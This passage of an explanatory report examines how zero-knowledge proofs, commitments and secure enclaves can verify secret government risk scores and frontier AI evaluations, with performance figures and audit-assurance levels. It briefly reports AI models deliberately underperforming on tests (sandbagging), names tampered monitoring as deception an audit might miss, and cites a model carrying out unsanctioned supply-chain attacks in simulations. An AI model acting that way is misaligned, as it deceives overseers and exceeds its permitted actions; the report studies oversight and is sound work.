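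A proof about a model's results on one dataset may also reveal little about how it will treat the next applicant. Luck and colleagues showed that a company that knows the test data in advance can train a model that passes the audit with a valid proof but behaves badly on other cases. One of their models had a certified accuracy of over 99 percent on the audit data but was less than 30 percent accurate on new cases of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable to this attack. The cryptography worked as intended, and the remedy is to make the agency commit to its model before an auditor chooses the cases.

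### The American visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues illustrated their proposal with the US diversity visa lottery, which gives green cards to 50,000 people a year from countries that send few immigrants. The rule is public, so the question is whether the State Department follows it. The 2012 lottery initially produced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management. Some applicants suspect the draw is rigged, and winners may face reprisals at home from people who think they secretly helped the American government.

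Publishing the software would not have settled this, because the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw, and because the applicants' names are private. Under the proposal, the State Department would commit to the software and the applications, and prove that together they give the announced result. The random numbers would come from a seed, a starting value that determines them all. The seed would combine a public draw, a number the department had committed to beforehand, and something unique to each application, so that no single party could control it.

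An agency that adds random checks to a risk score could use the same method. Otherwise, an officer who wants to search a particular traveller can say the computer picked her at random, and she cannot disprove it.

The method does not prevent the department from rigging the lottery with fake applicants. It could insert "shills", applications from people who do not exist, and give any place they win to someone it favours. The proof would still be valid, because it shows only that the software ran correctly on the committed applications.

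### What the proofs leave open

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a score was computed correctly even if the input is false. Outsiders who create records could help by signing them digitally. If an airline signs each booking, the agency can prove that its input carries a valid signature without revealing the booking. Signatures don't help with RADAR-iTE, because a police officer judges whether each indicator applies. An inspector would have to compare a sample of the completed forms with the case files.

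Proofs also cover only the people whom the agency puts through the system. An officer who stops a traveller on a hunch produces no score and therefore no proof. The law could require a valid proof for every search, and an inspector could then compare the number of searches in the airport's log with the number of proofs. An agency could hide a gap between groups equally well by adding invented couples who passed or by leaving out couples who failed. Lists from registrars and airlines would expose either practice.

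An agency can prove that it applied a rule consistently even if the rule is bad. A judge or a cleared inspector who has read an indicator must decide whether it is justified, and Kroll and colleagues expected courts to keep this role. Predictive validity is partly arithmetic, so an agency could prove an AUC computed from committed scores and outcomes, but it usually supplies the outcomes itself. Court convictions, or the results of random checks supervised by an inspector, would be better evidence.

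Commitments would make the inspector's work more useful to the public. An inspector who has read the criteria can hash them and confirm that the hash matches the published one. Readers of the audit would then know that the rule the inspector approved is the one that produced their own results.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

Arms inspectors face a physical version of this problem. A country that promises to dismantle nuclear warheads has to show that they are real without revealing how it builds them. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method based on zero-knowledge proofs. Inspectors send neutrons through a reference warhead and the one due for dismantling, and detectors behind each warhead count the neutrons that get through.

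An ordinary image made this way would reveal the design. The host country therefore secretly preloads each detector with an agreed total minus the count it expects from a genuine warhead. If the total is 1,000 and 300 neutrons should arrive at a detector, the host loads 700. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, so the inspectors see a blank image, while a fake leaves a pattern. The host cannot prepare special detectors for a fake, because the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind which object. Later experiments used metal cubes in place of warheads.

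The method shows only that two objects match. If the reference warhead is a fake, other fakes can match it, so the inspectors need a separate reason to think it is real, such as having picked it themselves from a deployed missile. A published hash has the same weakness until an independent reviewer has read the rule behind it.

### How long a proof takes

Early systems for proving fairness handled only tiny models. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) proves individual fairness, which roughly means that similar people get similar results. It took several minutes for a neural network with 130 parameters (adjustable numbers). OATH, the system in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), proves that groups get similar results, both on test data and on the cases that users submit. In ZkAudit (2024), a developer commits to a model and its training data,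 proves that the model was trained on that data, and answers an auditor's questions with further proofs.

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that OATH would need 343,000 seconds, or about four days, for a model with 62,000 parameters. The paper's own system took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million. It is fast because it does not run the model on anyone. In a points score, the gap between two groups' average scores depends only on the points and on how common each indicator is in each group. If A (30 points) is 5 percentage points more common in one group, B (25 points) is 20 percentage points more common and the rest are equal, the gap is 30 × 0.05 + 25 × 0.20 = 6.5 points. For a neural network, Zhang and colleagues can prove only an upper limit on the gap. Flag rates can also differ despite such a limit, because two groups with the same average can have different shares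 above the cut-off.

Proofs that a large language model produced a given output have become much faster. *DiFR (2025)* cites a general-purpose tool that took about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, for each token (a word or part of a word) from a model with seven billion parameters. Newer figures come from several sources. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference (2026)* reports measurements of an older system, zkLLM, and *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of its own system. *zkLLMPoT (2026)* describes a way to prove how well a committed model does on texts that an auditor picks, and Xia and colleagues give its timings. A blog post by the technology company noze, *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, gives the start-up Attestable's figures.

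| System | Model size | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 2.4 seconds |
| DeepProve | 124 million | 0.34 seconds per token | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve | 270 million | 0.7 seconds per token | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for one text of 512 tokens | under 0.5 seconds |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 0.02 seconds per token | 0.2 to 0.6 seconds |

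The hardware and settings differ, so the table does not rank the systems. Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one can still take far longer than running the model. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the model had produced in less than a tenth of a second. The paper's method, which splits the proof into parts that run in parallel, made proving up to 6.8 times as fast.

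Risk scores are far smaller than these models. If the Home Office's tool were a simple points score, proving the results for the 16,600 proposed marriages it received in one year would take about 330,000 equations, plus those for the hashes. A random forest with 100 trees, each ten levels deep, might need 10,000 equations per couple, or 166 million for the year. Xia and colleagues put a single pass of a seven-billion-parameter language model over 2,048 tokens at about ten trillion multiplications. Computing time is therefore not a major obstacle for the scores that governments use today.

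The software is a more serious concern, because a program can prove less than its users think. In the public version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues tested, the model's weights were not tied to the statement being proved, so a run with altered weights still passed verification. An agency using software with this flaw could change its criteria after committing to them, and every proof would still look valid. The proof software contains no criteria, so an agency can publish it and let independent experts search for such errors. Attestable's speed is harder to rely on for an audit because, as of mid-August, the company had not named its proof system or published the parameters behind its security claims.

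No government appears to use zero-knowledge proofs to account for a risk score. An agency would have to build them into its system from the start, as Kroll and colleagues stressed, and no law obliges it to. Courts would need experts to explain what a proof means, and American courts took years to accept DNA evidence. But a proof would have helped in the SyRI case, where the Dutch State told the Hague court that its secret model was a "simple decision tree" and the judges could not check this. Kroll and colleagues note that an agency can prove any property that a second program could test for, and the shape of a model is such a property.

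### Proofs that have to last

Someone an agency flags in 2027 may still be fighting the decision in 2035, so the cryptography behind the proof has to hold at least that long. It became less certain that it will on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings do not affect the new American standards for cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods.

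Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the findings affect any proof system. zkLLM and DeepProve use commitments that rely on elliptic curves, a kind of mathematics in which some calculations are easy to do but thought to be practically impossible to reverse with today's computers. A large enough quantum computer could reverse them, whatever the findings show. Other systems build their commitments from hashes alone. One of the new American standards also relies only on hash functions, which is some reassurance about the security of these systems.

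A commitment can fail in two ways. If it is no longer binding, the agency can open its 2027 commitment in 2035 and show the court a different, harmless rule. If it is no longer hiding, anyone who kept a copy of the published values may be able to recover the criteria or people's data, and the agency can't withdraw what it has published.

No commitment can guarantee both hiding (the published value doesn't reveal the rule) and binding (the agency can't later substitute another rule) against unlimited computing power. If the published value could equally well have come from any rule, a powerful enough computer could find a second rule that fits it. If only one rule fits, a powerful enough computer could find that one. Designers have to decide which failure would be worse. Criteria lose their value once an agency has replaced them, but a record that police suspected someone of extremism can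 harm that person for life, so there is a good case for putting hiding first when the data are sensitive.

A proof from 2027 is still good evidence if the weakness becomes known later, provided that an independent record confirms its date. But a government may learn of a weakness before its critics do. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government before telling the public. An auditor who checks an agency's proofs is relying on the agency not having learned from the government's intelligence service how to forge them.

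Switching to hash-based commitments need not make proofs slower. Xia and colleagues proved the same block of a language model with elliptic-curve and with hash-based commitments. The hash-based proof was about seven times as large, at 6.6 megabytes, but took a third less time to produce and 60 percent less time to check. The two versions also used different kinds of arithmetic, so the commitments may not explain the whole difference.

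An agency can also publish one commitment of each kind and prove that both contain the same rule. Like using enclaves from two manufacturers, this makes forgery harder but theft easier. If a weakness is discovered while the old commitments still hold, the agency can commit to its old rules again with a sounder method. It could also deposit the rule and its random number with a court in a sealed envelope when it first publishes the hash. The judge in 2035 could then open the envelope even if the commitment scheme had been broken.

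## The same methods applied to frontier AI models

The enclave protocol in *Attestable Audits* and most of the fast proof systems were designed for AI models, not risk scores. People who test a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have much the same problem as someone auditing a secret score. The developer hides the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, because they are expensive to produce and a thief could use them without the developer's safeguards.

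The tester may also have reason to keep test questions secret. Questions about nuclear weapons can be classified, and any question stops being useful once a developer has trained a model on it, because the model can then answer correctly without the ability that the question should measure. The Home Office hides its marriage indicators for a similar reason, but AI testers have some evidence to justify the worry. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong signs that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions.

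Developers can still inflate their scores when the questions are hidden. The same paper cites a laboratory that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

Who can keep a secret depends on how the test runs:

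| Arrangement | Does the tester see the weights? | Does the developer see the questions? |
|---|---|---|
| The tester queries the model on the developer's computers | No | It can |
| The developer hands over a copy of the model | Yes | No |
| The developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof of the result | No | Yes, because it runs the model on them |
| Both sides send their secrets to an enclave | No | No, if the enclave is secure |

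### Access by agreement

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do work that resembles a confidential audit. AISI describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models not yet available to the public, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often send CAISI versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so testers can see what a model can do as well as what it refuses.

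Access by agreement can work quickly. When Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the British institute was the only non-American body that could examine it. Within a week, the institute publicly warned that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, according to the think tank CEPA.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that as of December 2025 most private evaluators had only the access that an ordinary customer has. Developers set the terms in confidential contracts and could influence what the evaluators published. Some evaluators also depended on the developers for money.

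### Classified tests

Only people with a security clearance can write and mark some questions, because others cannot tell whether an answer reveals a secret or only sounds as if it does. *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (Axios, November 2024) reported on tests of whether Anthropic's model Claude would give out sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic worked on them with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear arsenal.

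A developer may find it hard to act on a classified result. If the testers can say only that the model revealed something secret, the developer, like a person given a vague gist, does not know what to correct. A tool that blocks dangerous answers without explaining why they are dangerous might help. NNSA, the national laboratories and Anthropic have worked on a similar tool that detects when an AI model is supplying nuclear knowledge that someone could misuse, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company on Tool*. If developers used it to pick out suspicious users, it would be a risk score, and most of the people it flagged would probably be harmless because very few users are dangerous.

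The US government has also begun to build a secret score for AI models. In June 2026 an executive order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), they must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government early access for up to 30 days. The White House finished the framework for this in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

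The NSA has a large part in the programme. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, but it names no source for this. If the report is right, the programme is less voluntary than the executive order suggests, and a developer whose model fails may be unable to check why.

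### AVERI's levels of assurance

Brundage and most other leading proponents of independent AI audits agree that some audits can establish more than others. *Frontier AI Auditing*, from AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The paper's cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | What the auditor can see | Time and cost | What the audit could miss |
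|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of one system, through queries, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Key systems in more depth, full safety documents, interviews with staff | Months; $1 million or more | Anything outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | All models, training data and decisions | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampered monitoring |
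| AAL-4 | All of this, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. They count the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible but might become so in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily.

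The levels would also be useful for describing audits of risk scores, because they indicate how much dishonesty an audit could withstand. Canada's inspectors could demand nearly every document, which resembles AAL-3. But they relied on the border agency's own figures and seem not to have run its scenarios themselves, so their ability to detect problems would have been closer to AAL-2.

### AI models in enclaves

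In 2024 OpenMined, the non-profit behind the Christchurch Call trial, tested an enclave with the British institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which was in effect a rehearsal. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The two sides wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and data, approved it, and ran it on an Nvidia H100, a graphics chip with enclave features. The process took just over 28 minutes with everyone on one call. The computation took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, which would probably take much longer with real secrets.

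Schnabl and colleagues measured how much computing *Attestable Audits* requires with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The enclave had limited memory and could not use a graphics chip, so they compressed each weight to four bits. For comparison, they also ran the model at higher precision on a graphics chip.

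| | Enclave | Same processor power, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At the paper's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a graphics chip. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but that compares an ordinary processor with the graphics chip. A test in which the model writes a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and under an hour and a half on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that an enclave on a graphics chip could reduce the overhead to about five times.

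In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare it to an exam whose questions the student has not seen. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, using unused prompts on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the testers could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

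The design in *Double Blind Evals* also lets each side hide part of its code. Software checks that the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. But running Google's model with only open-source components would have required a great deal of extra engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect.

The testers also had to trust Google because it owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave's secrecy. But the memory attacks described earlier needed only physical access to the machine, and one of the devices used in them can forge attestations on the type of Intel enclave used in this trial. Google probably has more to lose than to gain from stealing a few prompts,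 but a government with classified questions should still want a different host.

Frontier models are also too large for this set-up. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, like the one in the trial. OpenMined warned in a 2024 paper that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. Government may run the next trials, since NIST plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both the developer's model and other people's data.

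### Proofs of a test result

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zkSNARKs, a compact kind of zero-knowledge proof, to the same problem. The developer fixes its private weights, runs the model on a public test and proves that each output was computed correctly. It then packages the proofs into a certificate that the model reached a stated accuracy or fairness figure. A customer can check the certificate without running the model.

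Researchers have since reported proofs for models with up to 31 billion parameters. At the speed of the 13-billion-parameter system in the previous section, a test with 500 texts of 512 tokens would take about 18 hours. If the time grew in proportion to model size, the same test on a trillion-parameter model would take about two months on the same hardware. At the speed the start-up Attestable reported for its 31-billion-parameter model, the 500 texts would take less than an hour and a half.

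To produce the proof, the developer has to run the model on the questions, so the developer sees them all. This makes the method unsuitable for classified questions, even with faster proofs. It works better for questions that the tester will use only once and reveals after the developer has committed to its weights.

### A correct test can be the wrong test

An auditor can run the invented risk score on all 32 possible profiles and see its output for each one. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts, and it answers with open-ended text instead of a flag. A test can therefore cover only a tiny sample of what the model might do.

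If a model gives no dangerous answers to 500 questions, its true rate of dangerous answers to questions of that kind could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, someone who asked 1,000 similar questions would almost certainly get a dangerous answer. The test is also weak evidence about questions of a different kind, and people who want to misuse a model will look for those.

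The result also depends on the tester's skill. A risk score gives the same total whoever runs it, but a model that fails a hacking task with a plain prompt may succeed with better instructions, software tools or more attempts. Testers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". Some models also deliberately underperform in tests, which is known as "sandbagging". An enclave or a proof can show that the agreed test ran correctly on the agreed model, but a weak test will still give a misleading result.

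A certificate is stronger evidence when the score is high than when it is low. If the questions are new to the model, a high score on hard problems is hard to get without real ability. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the prompts were poor, or that the test program was broken. Developers benefit from low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, so the tester should write the prompts and choose the tools, and the certificate should cover the prompts and tools as well as the model's weights.

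### Is the tested model the one people use?

Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can assess one system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. A developer may have dozens of versions of a model, including some that only its own staff use, and the auditor may see the best-behaved one. Rotterdam's welfare score changed every year, but a developer can change a model's filters, instructions or tools at any time after the test.

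*Attestable Audits* offers a partial solution. Users would talk to the model inside an enclave, and each answer would come with an attestation linking it to the audited weights and their test results. But the protocol also allows a developer to audit a compressed copy and give users the full model. In the paper's experiment, the full model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on the knowledge test, partly because of the compression. Testing only the compressed copy for dangerous abilities could therefore understate what users can do with the full model.

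A model that can run code and browse the web can do things that a model with identical weights cannot do in a plain chat window. A developer would therefore have to include the tools, instructions and filters in the attestation, and agree with the tester on which changes require a new test. AAL-2 auditors would also compare statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models.

Testers need both the public version of a model and a version without safeguards. Testing without safeguards is the right way to find out what a thief could do with stolen weights, but it cannot show whether the public version would refuse a dangerous request.

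### What AI testers could take from government oversight

Canada's inspectors have a statutory right to demand documents, whereas the British and American institutes depend on agreements with developers. A company that dislikes a finding could give the institute less access next time. A legal right of access would remove that threat, but it would not guarantee cooperation, since the Canadian inspectors complain of resistance despite their rights. Testers also need the developer's engineers to remove safeguards and explain how the model works, so a law would have to require that help as well as the documents.

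Requiring AI developers to keep records would deal with some of the tricks that are still possible when test questions are secret. A developer that runs thousands of tests could lose its records, as Canada's border agency did, or keep only the flattering ones. A law could require the developer to log each important test before it starts, with a hash of the weights, the settings and the number of attempts, and to add the result afterwards. An auditor who saw such a log would find all 27 versions of the model on the leaderboard. Hiding a bad result, as Australia's Department of Home Affairs did with its report on terrorism risk tools, would also be harder.

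Public access to findings is worse in the United States. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order. The Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026) released a letter to the White House about those reports. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed the details of CAISI's agreements with three companies from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The British institute, UK AISI, has continued to publish, and in September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations.

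Publishing a model's test results does less harm than publishing the questions, because a developer cannot train a model on its score. Criminals could still use a result, such as 12 of 40 hacking tasks solved, to choose a model, which is a reason to delay a report until the developer has added safeguards. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government, recommends that evaluators publish enough for readers to understand and trust their results. Testers with classified questions could still do this by publishing their method, the number of tasks and the number the model solved. The NSA could also publish how many models it has examined and how many it has objected to, without revealing any of its tests.
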